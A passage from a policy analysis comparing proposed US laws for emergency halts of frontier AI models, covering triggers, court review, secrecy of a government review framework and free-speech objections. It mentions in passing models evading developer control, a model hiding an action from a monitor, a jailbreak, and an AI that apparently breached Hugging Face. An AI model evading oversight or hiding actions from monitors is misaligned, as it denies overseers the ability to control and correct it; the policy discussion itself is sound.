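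The trigger in the FRONTIER Act is a risk of future harm, so the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt. The risk must also come from one of several listed causes, including weapons assistance that isn't available from public sources, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. The jailbreak of Fable 5 might have qualified if officials had evidence that it could lead to an attack on that scale.

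The power in the Kill Switch Act applies only after an incident has occurred. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which is broader than the bill's text. But some of the incidents the bill lists involve no harm. A model that concealed one action from a monitor would meet the definition of an incident, although the response would have to be proportionate. A jailbreak that a researcher discovered and reported, with no attack, probably would not meet it.

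The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, published by Broadband Breakfast (2026), notes that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began during a test with an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have applied to this breach, even though the breach made the bill newsworthy.

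It might also miss new releases. A company is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, that could exclude a model released in June, because nobody paid for it the year before. The department could correct this when it updates the definitions. A court might also read "technology" to mean a company's models as a group, but an emergency power should not depend on that reading.

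The three proposals differ most in who has to act to keep an order in force. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must make a new written finding every 90 days. Under ARI's plan, the government must go to court within three days. The court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the order would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period, whose length ARI does not specify. Under the Kill Switch Act, the order stays in force without further action until the department withdraws it or a court strikes it down.

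The FRONTIER Act's weak point is the first 45 days of an order. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, and no court could review it until a final order followed, except on constitutional claims. The developer could request a hearing, at which the government would have to show adequate evidence, but the department would have 30 days to decide and would be judging its own order. If the department let the provisional order lapse, a non-constitutional challenge would never reach a court. A shutdown like the one in June would end before a court could review it on those grounds. For a company that replaces its best model about every seven weeks, 45 days is also most of the time that model remains its best.

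ARI's 72-hour deadline would prevent that, but three days is very little time to investigate a frontier model. The June directive came on a Friday, so the government would have had to file its case by Monday. If the evidence was still weak, a judge might let a dangerous model return. ARI reduces this risk by keeping the order in force while the court considers the case.

The FRONTIER Act handles partial orders better than the other two. The Secretary could suspend a model for certain users, purposes or channels, or only where particular safeguards were missing. The Secretary would have to state in the order what would end it and, if a fix would help, how the developer could fix the problem. In June, such an order could have let vetted defenders keep their access and specified what Anthropic had to repair.

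The Kill Switch Act has the most practical list of steps short of a shutdown. Officials writing its rules would have to consider measures such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. They would also have to weigh whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out any order itself, since the government would have no direct access to its servers. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

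The threshold for halting an ordinary release is too high for an early one. If the model's patches started crashing records systems at five hospitals, officials would have a good reason to halt the release, even though the harm might fall far short of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks of AI developers, wants the FRONTIER Act to let officials push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The case for this is strongest when a model has skipped part of its review. The developer accepted a conditional permission in exchange for speed, so officials should be able to withdraw that permission when a condition is not met or the expected benefits disappear, much as the FDA can revoke an EUA. They should give their reasons, and the developer could appeal while the model is off.

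### Where the bills stand

Representatives introduced both bills on July 23. The Kill Switch Act is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its sponsor, California Democrat Ted Lieu, told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass it before the new members take their seats in January. He has since won a leadership post among House Democrats, which should help him win support from his own party.

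The FRONTIER Act is in the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On November 19 his Democratic partner, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a new version. The bill as introduced would block new state rules on AI developers in several areas, while Trahan's version would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one.

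Her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The published descriptions of the changes don't mention the halt power, and the outline had not become a bill by late November.

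Bills that don't pass by early January lapse, and their sponsors have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause could make his signature harder to get, because the bill's procedure would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could go straight to court to challenge any other restriction imposed for that reason.

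That clause applies only when officials act because of catastrophic risk. An administration could use export controls again by citing a lesser danger or foreign policy reasons. The clause would therefore prevent the president from bypassing the new procedure in the gravest cases, but not in milder ones.

### The charge of licensing without law

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration has built a licensing system without authority from Congress. He concedes that no single step amounts to one and bases his argument on the sequence. The White House issued an order in June that disclaimed licensing, Commerce pulled Anthropic's models ten days later, and OpenAI agreed to a limited preview two weeks after that. In his view, a company that has just seen a rival lose its main product can't treat a government request as optional.

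The sequence of events fits his explanation but doesn't rule out others. OpenAI may have agreed partly because it shared the government's concerns or wanted good relations with a large customer, and Altman's annoyance shows only that the company would have preferred an open launch. But the practical effect matters more than the legal label, because a sensible developer would now ask the government before releasing a similar model.

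The government has a serious case for acting quickly. A model that helps attackers break into computer systems can do damage within days, and a public hearing might take longer. Officials may also be unable to describe a jailbreak without teaching it to more people. Conner accepts part of this, writing that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

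He wants a temporary power with limits, including mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. These limits are compatible with the security case, because officials can keep a jailbreak secret while publishing who may halt a model, on what grounds and for how long.

Conner's distrust is partly about this administration. When it took Anthropic's models off the market, it was already fighting the company in court over the Pentagon's decision to call Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The jailbreak was a reason to act against any developer, so the dispute doesn't prove retaliation. But because the government never published its evidence, Anthropic's rivals and customers can't tell which motive mattered more. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that under the Kill Switch Act, too, the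 Trump administration would decide when to use the power. A statute with named officials and quick court review would not remove that problem, but it would make a decision based on a grudge harder to defend.

### Secrecy and the advantage of large companies

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led more than 25 organizations from the left and right in asking the White House to publish its review framework. The White House had left most smaller and open-source developers out of its preview, and the organizations argue that this secrecy entrenches the largest companies, Stan reports.

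A developer that knows the rules can plan its training, tests and launch date around them, while one that doesn't may spend months building a model that officials will hold back. This gives the large companies an advantage, but they also bear most of the burden. Anthropic and OpenAI are the two that lost sales this summer, and the framework reportedly doesn't cover open models. Among smaller companies, those building closed models and approaching the frontier have the best grounds for complaint.

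A security company on a partner list that gets a powerful model two months before its competitors can find more flaws and win their customers. Conner gives a political example, in which the administration could treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and leave out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the secrecy of the list would make it hard to detect. For an emergency release, officials could publish the criteria for choosing partners immediately and the partners' names once the danger had passed. They could also admit any organization that maintains the affected software, including competitors of existing partners.

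*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for Lawfare, lists what outsiders still couldn't find out, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Publishing either answer wouldn't help an attacker much. The details that need protection can stay in the classified benchmark, so the security case for hiding the rules is weak.

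### Free-speech objections

The First Amendment limits the government's power to stop people from publishing. A developer might argue that its model is speech and that a review before release is therefore censorship. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Mark and Scher, who favor restrictions on dangerous models, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

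Their main precedent is a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a license to publish his encryption program. A district court treated the software as speech. Mark and Scher read the appeal decision as distinguishing code that people read from code that only instructs a machine. Weights are closer to the second kind, since nobody can understand an argument by reading billions of numbers. But the appeal left no binding precedent, so the question is still open.

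Even if weights count as speech, Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow an approval process with proper safeguards. The Supreme Court required similar safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), when it struck down a state's film censorship. The censor could ban a film without going to court, and the owner had to start a lawsuit that might drag on. The Court said the censor must carry the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling. ARI's emergency power comes close to meeting both requirements. The first 45 days under the FRONTIER Act would be more vulnerable to challenge, although a developer could still bring a constitutional claim then.

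Mark and Scher also expect courts to require new legislation from Congress before an agency can run an approval system for AI. If they are right, the present arrangement is safe from legal challenge mainly because developers keep agreeing to it. An expedited track would have the same weakness. A company that disliked the conditions of an emergency permission could refuse them and release the model anyway, unless officials again threatened it under some other law.

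The free-speech objection is much stronger when officials object to what a model says rather than what it helps people do. Conner fears that the administration could secretly demand political changes to a model's answers before allowing its release, and cites the president's order against "woke AI". A rule about how a model describes an election would be hard to defend even in an emergency, whereas a rule against helping anyone write malware restricts a dangerous service. A written list of permitted conditions, limited to safety and security, would let a developer refuse a political demand and justify the refusal in court.
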